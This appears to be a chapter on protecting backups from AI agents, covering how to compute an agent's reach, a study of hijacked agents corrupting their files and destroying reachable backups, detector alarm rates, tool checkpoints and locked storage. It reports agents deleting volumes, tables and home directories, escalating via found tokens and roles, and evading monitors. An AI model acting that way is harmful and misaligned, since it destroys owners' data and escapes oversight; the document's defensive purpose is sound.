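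Security researchers often use "blast radius" to mean what a compromised account can damage. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) weights each service by importance, adds up the weights of the services reachable from a compromised point, and multiplies the total by the probability of compromise there. The accounts most likely to be compromised should therefore control the least, and these presumably include the account of any agent that reads web pages and other people's files.

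For backups, however, a sum of weights can mislead. An agent that can delete nine of ten equally important copies scores 9, and one that can delete all ten scores 10. The scores are close, but the owner can recover only in the first case. To estimate the risk of total loss, a company should instead add up the probabilities of compromise for only the accounts that can reach every copy, provided that no two of them are likely to be compromised at the same time.

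### How to compute an agent's reach

The permissions granted to an agent often greatly exceed what its task needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of an agent asked to summarise the open issues in one software repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but a common type of broad token gives the agent about 40, including 16 that can make changes, and lets it use them in every repository its user can access. Parkinson and colleagues call an agent's reach its effective authority. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on authorization for agents, describes a related approach that maps permissions as a network and counts every resource reachable from a given account.

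An owner can work out an agent's reach with a list and some patience:

1. Write down everything the agent's own account can do.
2. Add what the agent could do with every password, key or token it can read, including any in files, logs and settings.
3. Add the permissions of every role it can take on. A role is a set of permissions that an account may adopt temporarily.
4. Add anything it can get another service to do for it, and any permission it can grant itself.
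5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the longer list until a complete pass adds nothing.

The process ends because a company has a finite number of accounts, secrets and roles. The owner then checks each backup against the finished list. A backup is within the agent's reach if the agent can delete it, overwrite it, shorten its retention period, destroy its encryption key or remove every account that could restore it.

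The repetition matters because secrets lead to other secrets. At PocketOS, the agent needed only one token from an unrelated file. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that an agent without permission to delete a snapshot might still take on a backup administrator's role, edit the access rules, or use an unrestricted helper service.

Two other sources of reach are easy to overlook. If an agent has already read a token, revoking its access to the file does not remove the token from its session. Parkinson and colleagues propose a similar rule for sensitive information, which would count against an agent until the session ends and its contents are discarded. People can also extend an agent's reach by approving its requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. A backup that the agent can delete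 with a busy employee's approval is safer than one it can delete alone, but the owner should not count it as out of reach.

An AWS tool can do part of the work. It evaluates several layers of access rules together and lists the users and roles within an organisation that can access selected storage buckets, database tables and database snapshots. It helps only with the permissions AWS manages, so the owner still has to look for passwords in project files and for accounts with other providers.

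Jarmak also recommends testing the separation by attempting a forbidden change with the agent's ordinary identity, which the system that holds the data must refuse. The owner should use a disposable copy, because the test will delete it if the separation has failed. Jarmak advises repeating the tests after any change to a role or permission. As Jarmak acknowledges, the case for these practices rests on incident reports and individual companies' accounts, since nobody has compared the practices in a controlled study.

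### Four copies, one survivor

A hypothetical company keeps four sets of backups. Nightly snapshots of its database and a weekly copy in a storage bucket are both in its main cloud account. The company's software sends another weekly copy to a second cloud provider, and a machine at another site fetches a copy once a month. The company gives an agent permission to maintain the database.

| Pass | What the agent's reach gains | Backups that come within reach |
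|---|---|---|
| Start | Full control of the database, including its snapshots | Nightly snapshots |
| 1 | The deployment server, through a token in a project file | None |
| 2 | The backup role, which the deployment server may take on | Weekly copies in the main account |
| 3 | The second provider's account, through a password that the backup role can read | Copies at the second provider |
| 4 | Nothing | None |

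The monthly copy survives because nothing in the company's other systems can log in to the machine that fetches it. That machine has a read-only login to the main account.

If the owner had checked only the agent's own permissions, they would have found the nightly snapshots at risk and counted three safe sets. The copy at the second provider is on another company's hardware in another building, so it is close to independent if the danger is a fire or a failed disk. But an adversary can reach it with a stored password, so one value of *b* cannot describe a copy's independence from every kind of loss.

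Deleting the token from the project file would put both weekly copies out of the agent's reach, but only until somebody saves another token there. The company would have to keep such secrets out of every file the agent can read. The monthly copy doesn't need this precaution, but if the company relied on it alone, it could lose a month of work. And if the company encrypted the monthly copy with a key that the backup role can destroy, anyone using that role could make the copy useless.

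This kind of calculation assumes that systems enforce the permissions they record. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got around the isolation OpenAI intended for them. An owner should therefore treat the result as a lower bound on what an adversary could do.

### A test with a compromised agent

In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) directly tested how reach affects recovery. Such measurements are rare. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in 27 works, none of which reported how often recovery succeeded, how much it discarded or what resources it required.

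Chen and colleagues studied agents that run on a user's own computer and keep files that shape their later behavior: instructions, settings and memories of earlier sessions. An agent needs permission to update some of these files to do its job. An outsider who hijacks it can use that permission to plant false memories, change its instructions or delete them.

The researchers assumed that an outsider had already hijacked the agent through planted text, and did not test whether this could happen. The hijacked agent carried out the outsider's wishes under its own account. They also assumed that the operating system's core, the monitoring software and the protected backup storage were trustworthy. All three ran under a different principal, and the agent had no permission to write to them.

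In the recovery test, the researchers took a snapshot of the agent's files after a session, made one legitimate change, corrupted the files, and then tried to restore the snapshot. They stored the snapshot under either a separate principal or the agent's own. In half of the cases, the attack also tried to destroy any backup the agent could reach.

| Where the backup was | Ordinary corruption | Corruption and destruction of reachable backups |
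|---|---|---|
| Under a separate principal | Recovered | Recovered |
| Under the agent's own principal | Recovered | Backup gone, recovery failed |

In another test of eight attacks on different kinds of file, the protected storage restored every file exactly, and the agent worked again.

The two arrangements differed only when the attack targeted the backups, so an owner who tested only against ordinary corruption would have judged them equally good. This result nearly follows from the set-up, because storage that an agent cannot change should survive whatever the agent does. It is not an estimate of how often protected backups survive in practice, or evidence that a company's separate account is out of the agent's reach. If the agent could read a password for the second principal, as in the invented company, the separation would not protect the backups.

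### Blocking and detecting the damage instead

Chen and colleagues also asked whether an owner could stop the corruption or catch it as it happened, which would make recovery less important. They tested five ways of protecting the agent's main memory file against six kinds of change. Making the file read-only blocked direct edits, but the agent could still replace or delete the whole file, even when the system administrator owned it. Three stronger controls, a setting that makes a file unchangeable and the Linux security tools AppArmor and Landlock, blocked all six kinds of change. However, they also blocked an update that the operator had approved, because it came from the same account and went to the same file as the hostile change.

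This conflict is less serious for finished backups. An agent often needs to change its memory but seldom needs to change last Tuesday's copy of a database, so blocking every change to finished backups rarely interferes with its work. Blocking every change becomes a problem if the agent must also delete expired backups, because the company then has to let it delete some backups and not others.

To test detection, the researchers assembled 55 attacks. In 35, planted text had led the model to make the harmful change, and in the other 20 the researchers carried out the change under the agent's account. They compared how often each detector flagged these attacks with how often it flagged 60 runs of normal work. Some methods could assess only certain kinds of attack:

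| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to the protected files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Activity matching fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of requests to the operating system | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual links between programs and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| CART | Edits of suspicious size or timing | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

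AIDE flagged all 32 normal runs in which the agent changed its own files and none of the 28 in which it did not, because it was detecting change, which an agent's ordinary work also produces. CART, a simple decision tree trained on examples, raised far fewer false alarms, but it could not assess 32 of the 55 attacks and caught only about 27% of all 55.

False alarms matter even more than these figures suggest, because most runs are not attacks. If one run in 1,000 were an attack (an invented figure), only about one alert in 560 would point to a real attack at AIDE's rates, and staff would soon stop reading the alerts.

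The records were much better at showing who had changed what. In all 21 attacks and all 21 matched runs of normal work, they showed which file had changed and that the agent had changed it. But the records looked much the same in both groups, so they could support an investigation but not establish whether a change was hostile.

Detection might work better for backups, since agents rarely have an ordinary reason to delete them. An alert on every backup deletion could catch the harmful ones with few false alarms. Chen and colleagues did not test this, and even a quick alert may arrive after the agent has deleted the last copy it can reach.

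### What a restoration discards

Every successful restoration in the main recovery test also erased the one legitimate change made after the snapshot. The researchers had built that loss into the test, so they separately measured how much an agent's files normally change. In 236 normal sessions, the agent changed an average of 0.99 of its own files or groups of related files per session. It changed none in 86 sessions and never more than three.

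| Type of work | Sessions | Average number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 0.15 |
| Finding and combining information | 60 | 0.83 |
| Running and configuring systems | 66 | 2.09 |
| General assistance | 50 | 0.74 |

Restoring a snapshot taken just before the latest session would thus usually discard none of a coding agent's own state and about two items of an operations agent's. These numbers don't measure how valuable the changes were, and an owner can't multiply them by the number of sessions to estimate the loss over a longer period. If an agent edits the same memory file in ten sessions, restoring the version from before all ten affects one file but discards ten sessions of changes. The counts also leave out the work itself, such as a customer's booking or a program the agent wrote.

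All the live results come from one reference agent, a simplified version of the open-source OpenClaw, running on Linux. The researchers chose the four types of work for contrast and do not claim that these represent how people use agents. They tested the blocking controls on a single file. A cloud account divides permissions differently from a Linux computer, so the detection rates and the amount of work lost may differ there, but the finding about separate principals probably still holds.

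The researchers also knew which snapshot was clean, because they had caused the corruption and knew when it happened. An owner who discovers damage weeks later would have to choose a snapshot, and might restore a recent one that already contains the corruption or an old one that lacks the good work done since.

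## Checkpoints, version history and snapshots the agent can reach

Most everyday undo mechanisms run under the same account as the agent. A coding tool saves checkpoints on the user's disk, Git keeps a project's history inside the project folder, and companies usually store cloud snapshots in the account that holds the original. An agent with enough access to do its work can often delete all of them. These mechanisms still reverse many ordinary mistakes, as long as the mistake affects something they save.

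### Checkpoints in coding tools

A coding tool's checkpoint holds files as they were before the agent changed them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code creates one at every user prompt. It keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved a copy. It tracks only the changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools, so rewinding does not restore a file that the agent altered or deleted with a shell command.

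That gap is serious because shell commands and scripts caused some of the worst losses on users' own computers. If Claude Code used its editing tool to create the script that emptied a Windows developer's project, a rewind could have removed the script but would not have restored the files it deleted.

Gemini CLI saves more. Google's *Checkpointing* says the program copies all the project's files into a second Git repository before an approved tool changes any of them. Restoring that copy should also repair later damage from a shell command. But Google gives file-writing tools as its examples of what triggers a checkpoint and doesn't mention shell commands, so a session that used only the shell might produce no checkpoint. The feature is off by default.

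According to Cursor's documentation as of July 2025, its checkpoints track only the agent's changes, and the editor cleans them up automatically. A reply in the company's forum thread *Cursor 3* confirms that they work the same way in version 3. One user reported in *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents* that restoring a checkpoint missed changes made by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for parts of a job. Claude Code has the same limitation for most subagents.

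GitHub's Copilot CLI can undo changes made by shell commands. It takes a snapshot of the workspace at every prompt, and rewinding restores the whole workspace to that snapshot. GitHub warns that rewinding also removes the user's own edits and any files created since then. It permanently deletes every later snapshot too, so someone who rewinds too far can't go forward again.

| Tool | When it saves | What a restoration covers | What it leaves out |
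|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At every prompt | Files changed with the agent's editing tools | Shell changes, most subagents' edits, linked files |
| Gemini CLI | Before an approved tool changes files, if switched on | All project files and the conversation | Anything outside the project |
| Cursor | At every prompt that leads to code changes | The agent's changes | The user's own edits |
| Copilot CLI | At every prompt | The whole workspace, including shell changes | Anything outside the workspace |

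Vaughan (2026) reports in *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* that OpenAI's Codex CLI had no dependable built-in undo in April 2026. OpenAI had removed an experimental undo command that caused more problems than it solved. Users were asking for a replacement that would restore files and conversation together, because an agent that still remembers the undone edits may misjudge what the project contains. In August, Vaughan (2026) still found gaps in Codex CLI and described AgentRewind, a research system by Zhuang and colleagues that restores both files and conversation.

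Tool checkpoints usually have little protection from the agent. Gemini CLI keeps its checkpoint repository in the user's home directory, as does Hermes Agent, which Nous Research describes in *Checkpoints and /rollback*. Any program running as the user can normally delete files there, including a shell command from the agent. When Codex mistakenly deleted users' home directories, it would also have removed any checkpoints stored there. Hermes keeps the checkpoints for every project in a single store, so one deletion could remove them all.

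### Git history, on the laptop and elsewhere

Git saves a version of a project at each commit, and that version remains available however the files change afterwards. It can therefore restore committed files after changes by shell commands that Claude Code's checkpoints miss. It does not save uncommitted work or files it is set to ignore, which often include credentials and local databases.

Vaughan recommends committing before and after every agent session and giving the agent its own branch, a separate line of versions. For more isolation, the Codex app gives each task a worktree, an extra working folder with its own branch. Branches and worktrees share one history, so an agent that can write to the folder holding it can delete any branch or the whole history. Vaughan's claim that a throwaway branch poses no risk to the main one therefore holds only for ordinary edits.

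Git normally keeps abandoned commits for some weeks, so people can often recover from a careless reset. Those commits are in the same folder, though, and the script that emptied the Windows project deleted files there too. Software other than the agent can also disturb uncommitted work. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Cursor's staff told a user whose changes had disappeared that the cause appeared to be a bug in an internal operation. They expected the user to recover the changes from a copy Git had set aside.

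A remote copy on a hosting service survives the loss of the local folder, but it contains only what people or agents have pushed (uploaded). An agent with permission to push can add versions. On an unprotected branch, it can usually also replace the existing history or delete the branch. The owner can block both actions on specific branches by setting branch protection rules on the hosting service.

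Anyone with admin rights to a repository can turn off branch protection or delete the repository. A coding agent often needs to push but rarely needs admin rights. If the owner protects the main branch and gives the agent a push-only token, the agent can add to the main branch's history but cannot erase it with that token. An agent that uses its owner's login may have admin rights too. Even with a push-only token, an agent can still erase work on unprotected branches.

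Clones on colleagues' computers offer some further protection, because an ordinary clone is a full copy of the repository, including its history. An agent running on one person's laptop would normally have no way to delete a clone on another's, although a clone that nobody has updated for a month will lack that month's work.

### Snapshots in the same account

Git is a poor place to keep a live database, so companies use snapshots, which the provider makes on a schedule or on request. A snapshot from a few minutes earlier would have restored almost everything in the 22 tables that Claude Opus 5 emptied on a personal website. The safest time to make one is just before an agent changes the database's structure or runs a bulk deletion.

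Whether snapshots outlive the original depends on the provider. The PocketOS backups disappeared from the dashboard along with the volume. If a provider manages snapshots separately, deleting one can require a separate permission. The owner can withhold that permission from a maintenance agent, which may need to create snapshots but seldom needs to delete them.

Denying an agent permission to delete snapshots stops mistaken deletions and the simplest deliberate ones. The agent may still be able to make the snapshots useless in another way, such as by destroying their encryption key. If it controls the backup schedule, it could also stop new snapshots from being made, and the existing ones would eventually expire without replacements. An administrator's role usually includes all of these powers, so removing only the right to delete snapshots may change very little.

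Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says its agent's checkpoints include code, files, the conversation and connected databases, and promises that "you never have to worry about losing your work." Jason Lemkin's successful rollback in 2025 is evidence that such a system can reverse a database error, even one the agent has called irreversible. But the promise is much too broad if an adversary controls the customer's account.

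### Soft delete and the power to skip the wait

A soft delete takes effect only after a waiting period in which somebody can reverse it. The Trash on a personal computer is similar, except that files often stay there until the user empties it. However, a program with ordinary permission to delete a file can usually bypass the Trash, as the command in Matt Shumer's screenshot did.

Railway's 48-hour delay now also covers backups and the kind of request that deleted the PocketOS volume. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so the delay would have left time to stop that deletion.

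A company that notices later may not be able to recover its data. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour wait ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, 15 hours before staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday. The wait must be longer than the time between the first harmful change and its discovery, plus the time needed to cancel the deletion. It must also cover the operation the agent performs. Emptying the tables inside a database leaves the volume in place, so it doesn't trigger a delay on deleting volumes.

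The owner should find out who holds each of these permissions:

- erasing an item before its wait ends, often called purging
- shortening the waiting period or turning it off
- closing the account or deleting the project that contains the item

If the token that deletes a volume can also purge it, the delay protects against one mistaken request but not two. An agent may purge the volume without hostile intent, for example if it is trying to free space and finds that the deleted volume still takes up storage.

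The owner can reserve these permissions for a person whose login the agent cannot use. It also helps if changes to the waiting period do not affect items already awaiting deletion. Notices of deletion should go to an address the agent cannot read or change, so it cannot hide them. If even the administrator cannot shorten the wait, soft delete becomes a form of locked storage.

### Five classes of reversibility

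Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools using their five-level scale of reversibility. The tools came from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software. A tool's level depends on what it does when it works as requested and on what the principal using it can restore.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
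| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The principal can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | Never act alone | 115 |

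The registry classifies only 31 of the 203 tools that change something as restorable, and 115 as irreversible. Its software treats any tool it does not recognise as irreversible unless trusted information supports another class. An owner can lower some actions to R1 by saving the earlier state first. If the software can't confirm that the copy exists, the action returns to its original class. In tests of this rule, the test software withheld every edit that had no available copy.

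Developers can attach hints to MCP tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive." Waghmare and Sufi compared classes derived from these hints with the labels in their own registry for 481 tools and found 118 differences. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the agent would need approval. For 20 of those, the agent could have proceeded without approval under the hints, but the registry required a person to agree. The registry's labels are drafts, so a difference does not show whether the hint or the label is wrong.

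They also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when their software would have asked for approval. It would have asked before the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked only nine more times than the simpler rule. It would have caught the 11 extra attacks only because it treats a web visit as a possible leak, so this result has little bearing on backups.

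The recovery experiments are much more directly relevant to backups. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing a file edit across four versions of a small text. They also ran 16 scenarios, each with two versions of the test data, for Git and the database program SQLite.

| Agent's action | Attempted undo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a file | Put the saved copy back | Exact restoration |
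| Edits a file, then a colleague edits another paragraph | Put the saved copy back | Colleague's work lost; merging the versions preserved it |
| Makes a Git commit | Move the branch back one commit | Measured state restored |
| Commits during an unfinished merge | Move the branch back one commit | Files restored, record of the merge lost |
| Makes a Git commit, then a colleague makes another | Move the branch back one commit | Colleague's commit removed from the branch, agent's commit still there |
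| Creates a database table | Delete the table | Usually restored; automatic numbering left an empty internal table |
| Changes a database row | Roll back after the tool has finished | No effect, because the change was already final |
| Changes a database row | Write the saved value back if nobody has changed the row since | Row restored |

The unfinished merge is an exception to the registry's claim that a Git commit is restorable. Until a merge of two branches is finished, Git keeps small marker files that record what it is combining. In both tests the undo restored the branch, the files and the changes prepared for the next commit, but not the markers. Someone who then committed could save the combined files without recording that they came from a merge, and might not notice because all the files would look right. Waghmare and Sufi point out that another undo procedure might work.

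In a similar test of unsaved drafts, reopening a closed browser tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored a draft from a rich-text editor. A single label for "close tab", such as "reversible", therefore cannot be right for every browser and web page.

The labels have had little independent checking. One reviewer, co-author Sufi, considered 150 of them with AI assistance and approved most of the ratings in batches. He rated 148 tools, matching the draft label for 75 and choosing a less reversible class for 67. Disagreement was greatest over the 31 tools that the registry labels restorable, where it matters most for an agent working alone. Sufi rated only one of them as restorable.

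The experiments used small local examples chosen to test particular claims, so they don't show how often recovery works in practice. They did not include simultaneous edits, crashes, expiring backups or permission changes, and they did not test whether the software resists tampering. A copy that makes an action restorable when the agent begins may be gone by the time somebody needs it. The software could treat deleting the copy as a separate, irreversible action, but it could block the deletion only if the request passed through it.

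### Saving state before every destructive action

Waghmare and Sufi's software can require a saved copy but leaves the owner to make and protect it. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes a system that makes and protects the copy itself. The model runs in a program that has no direct access to files or a shell and can only propose actions. A second program, the engine, checks each proposal and carries out those it allows. Before the engine overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, a component called Chronicle saves the earlier contents. The user can later order a rollback.

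By default, Chronicle keeps 100 snapshots for up to 30 days. These limits are similar to Claude Code's, but the two systems differ in who can delete the snapshots. Fokou keeps Chronicle's snapshots under the engine's control, and rules compiled into the engine block any attempt by the agent to modify them. The snapshots are on the same computer as the originals but outside the permissions of the program that runs the model. Chen and colleagues' hijacked agent failed to destroy backups that were separated in this way.

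The protection depends on the engine, which has full access to the computer. Fokou assumes that no attacker has compromised the engine or found another way to run code on the machine. A second agent running outside this system under the user's login could perhaps delete the snapshots. A failed disk could destroy both the snapshots and the originals.

Chronicle also has to identify what an action will destroy before the action runs. This is easy when the agent asks to delete one file, but much harder when it runs a script like the one that followed links from a disposable copy into a live project. Fokou's general principle also covers database writes, but the description of Chronicle mentions only files and configuration. If a session made more than 100 destructive changes, newer snapshots could replace the one taken before the first change, which might be the one the owner needs.

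Fokou tested the system under the assumption that an attacker already controlled the agent. With default settings, the system blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks, so about three got through. This figure measures prevention, and recovery from the remaining attacks would depend on what Chronicle had saved. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) likewise leaves rollback to the system supervising the agent, as one of six ways that system can intervene.

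### Why these mechanisms are still worth having

Copies that the agent can reach are worth keeping, even if the owner is worried about sabotage. The great majority of known losses were errors, and a reachable copy usually survives an error unless it is in the same folder, volume or account as what the agent deletes.

Copies the agent can reach are also recent, so restoring one loses less work. Suppose an agent damages a project 20 times a year, at random moments, and the company's only backup is a weekly copy that the agent can't reach. Each restoration would discard three and a half days of changes on average, for a total of 70 days over the year. If checkpoints could reverse 18 of the 20 mistakes within minutes, the company would need the weekly copy only twice and would lose about seven days of changes. These numbers are invented, but the advantage remains as long as checkpoints can reverse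 most mistakes.

Checkpoints, version history and snapshots are also quick to use. Lemkin could try a rollback himself, whereas Crane had to wait for Railway. A developer who can undo a bad edit without help is more likely to do so before other work builds on it.

Nous Research switched Hermes's checkpoints off by default because most users never restored one and the copies took up a noticeable amount of space. That default is reasonable for someone whose project is already in a remote Git repository. For a user whose files exist only on one laptop, checkpoints are worth the extra disk space, especially if they are on a drive that the agent cannot write to.

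## Separate, locked and offline backups

An agent that can delete checkpoints and snapshots can prevent recovery, so an owner who fears sabotage needs at least one copy that the agent can't delete. Companies already keep such copies, mainly because of ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's data and demand payment to unlock it. These criminals have the same reason to destroy backups as a hostile agent would.

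### What extortionists do to backups

In June 2014 an intruder got into the Amazon control panel of Code Spaces, which hosted programmers' code, and demanded a large fee. *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) reproduces the company's notice to its customers. Staff changed the panel's passwords, but the intruder had already created extra logins and began deleting things after noticing that staff were trying to regain control. Over about 12 hours the company lost all its snapshots and storage buckets and most of its servers. It said it could not continue trading.

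The company's list of losses included "offsite backups", so the intruder could delete at least some of those from the same control panel. The intruder had not managed to log in to the servers, but could delete the backups without that access. Some customers' code survived on the live servers after its backups were gone.

Ransomware groups now routinely attack backups. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It reports that in 2025 ransomware groups targeted backup systems and attackers deleted backups from cloud storage. *Organisations delusional about ransomware recovery capability* (Tredger, 2026) quotes a consultant at the security company Check Point, who says that attackers destroyed backups at South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service in June 2024.

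The most quoted figure on targeted backups comes from a survey of 1,300 organisations by Veeam (2025), which sells backup software. Computer Weekly reports that 89% of ransomware attacks targeted the backup repository, and that a third of repositories were modified or deleted in those cases. *Summary of the Veeam Ransomware Trends Report 2025*, by the backup storage vendor Object First, describes the 89% as a share of organisations, not attacks. It also notes that only 32% of respondents used repositories that block changes.

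Other surveys suggest that many victims still have something to restore:

| Source of the data | Finding on recovery | Finding on payment |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos, security vendor, 2026 survey | 66% of victims with encrypted data used backups | 48% paid and got data back |
| S-RM, incident-response firm, 2025 cases | 69% had mostly viable means of restoration | 24% paid, up from 14% in 2024 |
| Veeam, backup vendor, 2026 survey | Fewer than a third of victims recovered fully; the average was 72% of affected data | — |

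The Sophos figures come from the company's *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the S-RM figures from DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026), and the Veeam figures from Tredger. All three companies sell related products or services. They also count different things. For example, a victim who restored half of a database would count as having used backups in the first row and as not having fully recovered in the last. None of the figures estimates how often a hostile AI agent would succeed.

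S-RM also found confirmed data theft in 80% of its ransomware cases. Better backups would not have stopped those attackers from threatening to publish the stolen data.

### What each design leaves exposed

In the table, an agent with ordinary permissions can change the live data but has no special rights over backups. An administrator agent controls all of the company's main cloud account.

| Design | Agent with ordinary permissions | Administrator agent | Whom or what the owner still trusts |
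|---|---|---|---|
| Second account that pulls copies | Can spoil data before the next copy | Can also stop new copies | The second account's administrators and the backup software |
| Lock that some users may override | Cannot delete the copy | Can usually override the lock | Everyone who holds the override |
| Lock that no user may override | Cannot delete the copy | Cannot delete it directly, but may be able to close the account | The provider and whoever can close the account |
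| Deletion with several approvers | Can only ask | Can only ask, unless it controls the approval system | The approvers and their devices |
| Offline copy | Cannot reach it while disconnected | The same | Whoever stores and connects it |
| Second provider | Cannot reach it without a login | The same, but is more likely to find a login | The second provider and the people with access |

These designs work best together. A second account, for example, can hold locked copies, which then survive a mistake by its own administrator.

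### A second account that fetches its own copies

Many companies have each server send its backups to storage elsewhere, an arrangement called pushing. The server then needs a login for that storage, and an agent on the server may be able to use it. If the login permits deletion, the agent can erase the old copies. Even with an upload-only login, the agent can destroy an old backup if the storage lets a new file replace one of the same name.

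With pulled copies, the backup system runs in a second account and has a read-only login to the main one. It fetches the data on its own schedule, and the main account has no login to the second. People grant it write access to the main account only when they need to restore something. The monthly copy in the earlier hypothetical company survived because its owner had set it up this way.

An agent with ordinary permissions can still damage the live data and wait for the backup system to copy the damage. If the system keeps a fixed number of copies, enough bad ones will push out the good ones. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, published by the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre in November 2024, therefore recommends keeping copies for a fixed time instead.

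An agent with administrator access could stop new copies from arriving by removing the backup system's read-only login. NCSC guidance says that backups stopping should set off an alert, and that alerts must still reach the owner if the company's own systems are compromised.

The second account also needs different administrators. If one person manages both accounts from the same laptop, an agent on that laptop may reach both. Kutscher advises keeping backup systems out of the company's Active Directory, Microsoft's software for managing logins, so that an intruder who takes control of it doesn't get the backups too.

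Having the backup system pull the data lowers the risk of losing it but raises the risk of leaking it. A system that can read everything in the company is an attractive target for a thief, and its read-only login doesn't stop the thief from copying the data.

### Locks that can and cannot be lifted

With locked storage, the storage service blocks every deletion request until a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes this feature in Amazon S3, the company's main file-storage service. It works only where S3 keeps earlier versions of each file, and each lock protects a single version.

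If an agent uploads a new file under the same name as a locked backup, S3 stores it as another version and keeps the locked one. If the agent sends an ordinary deletion request, S3 reports success but only adds a delete marker, which hides the locked version without removing it. An owner who doesn't know this might give up on a backup that could still be restored.

Object Lock has two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can delete a locked version or change its lock. AWS's web console includes the override in these users' requests by default, so their deletions there succeed. An agent working through an administrator's browser could therefore delete a governance-locked backup without noticing that it had overridden the lock. Governance mode protects against most users' mistakes, but an agent with administrator access will often have the permission or be able to grant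 it to itself.

In compliance mode, no user can delete the locked version, shorten its retention period or change the mode. This applies even to the root user, the most powerful login for an AWS account. S3 also offers a legal hold, which has no end date. Anyone with the relevant permission can remove it, so a legal hold alone is poor protection from an agent with administrator permissions.

AWS Backup, which manages backups for several kinds of cloud resource, has a similar lock for a whole vault of backups. Its compliance mode begins with a grace period of at least three days in which users can still remove the lock. According to AWS, the vault's status reads "locked" during this time too, so the owner has to check the date when the lock becomes permanent. The grace period can last up to 36,500 days, about a century. A vault with such a long grace period would look locked but give almost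 no protection from an administrator.

The vault's owner can set a minimum retention period for new backups. Without one, an agent that controls the backup schedule could create backups that expire after a day. The minimum doesn't apply to backups that were already in the vault when the owner locked it.

A lock on deletion doesn't prevent other kinds of interference. A user with the right permission can disable a server image, which prevents its restoration until someone enables it again. The vault lock also doesn't stop users from sharing some disk snapshots outside the company. AWS advises restricting the permissions for both actions separately.

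When a request to change a backup is refused, the owner can learn of the attempt while the backup is still safe, so NCSC guidance recommends alerts for attempted changes as well as successful ones.

### Closing the account that holds the lock

AWS says that the only way to delete a version locked in compliance mode before its lock expires is to delete the AWS account that holds it. The same is true of backups under a vault lock. AWS keeps a closed account's contents for 90 days. If nobody reopens the account in that time, AWS deletes the backups, even if they are still locked.

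The risk depends on who can close the account. Only the root user can close a standalone AWS account, and only through the web console. An agent with a shell and an administrator's role therefore can't close one, but an agent using a browser in which the root user has signed in may be able to.

Many companies instead group their accounts into an organisation under one management account. According to AWS's *Close an account created in Account Factory*, the management account can close the others without their root logins, and software can send the request. An agent with administrator rights over the management account could therefore close a backup account in the organisation, even if the company carefully guards the backup account's own login. AWS limits closures in any 30 days to 10% of member accounts or ten accounts, whichever is greater, so the limit does little to protect a small company.

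The owner has to contact AWS Support to reopen a closed account and use its backups again. The owner must also pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure, so the practical deadline may come well before day 90. AWS sends the closure notice to the root user's email address, so the owner should keep that mailbox out of the agent's reach. The owner can avoid the management-account problem by putting the backups in a separate organisation.

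### When several people must agree

A company may need to delete a backup early, for instance because it contains something illegal. NCSC guidance suggests blocking destructive requests from all of the company's accounts, including administrator and backup software accounts. The backup provider then accepts exceptional requests only through a channel that both sides agreed on in advance and that doesn't depend on the company's ordinary systems. An AI agent with administrator access can then request a deletion but can't carry it out.

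AWS offers group approval for its most protected vaults, but mainly to restore access. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a vault whose backups are stored in an account that AWS owns, always under a compliance lock. Despite the name, the copies are still online. In June 2025, AWS began letting a team of approvers share these backups with a clean recovery account at no extra charge (AWS, 2025).

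The feature is for cases where an intruder has root access to the backup or management account. AWS explains in a blog post that the locked copies are safe, but without the feature their owner would depend on AWS Support to regain access. With an approval team, the owner can restore the backups elsewhere while trying to recover the account. This works even after somebody has closed the account, until the 90 days run out. In its documentation, AWS recommends managing the team from a second organisation so that a problem in the first doesn't also remove the approvers.

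When someone makes a request, each approver gets an email. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* explains that the decision is final once a set number of approvers have approved or refused the request, and that it lapses if too few answer in time.

Choosing that number involves a trade-off. Suppose a company has three approvers, each with a 10% chance of approving a harmful request and a 90% chance of being reachable in an emergency. If people decide independently, the results are:

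| Approvals required | Harmful request succeeds | Enough approvers are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 97.2% |

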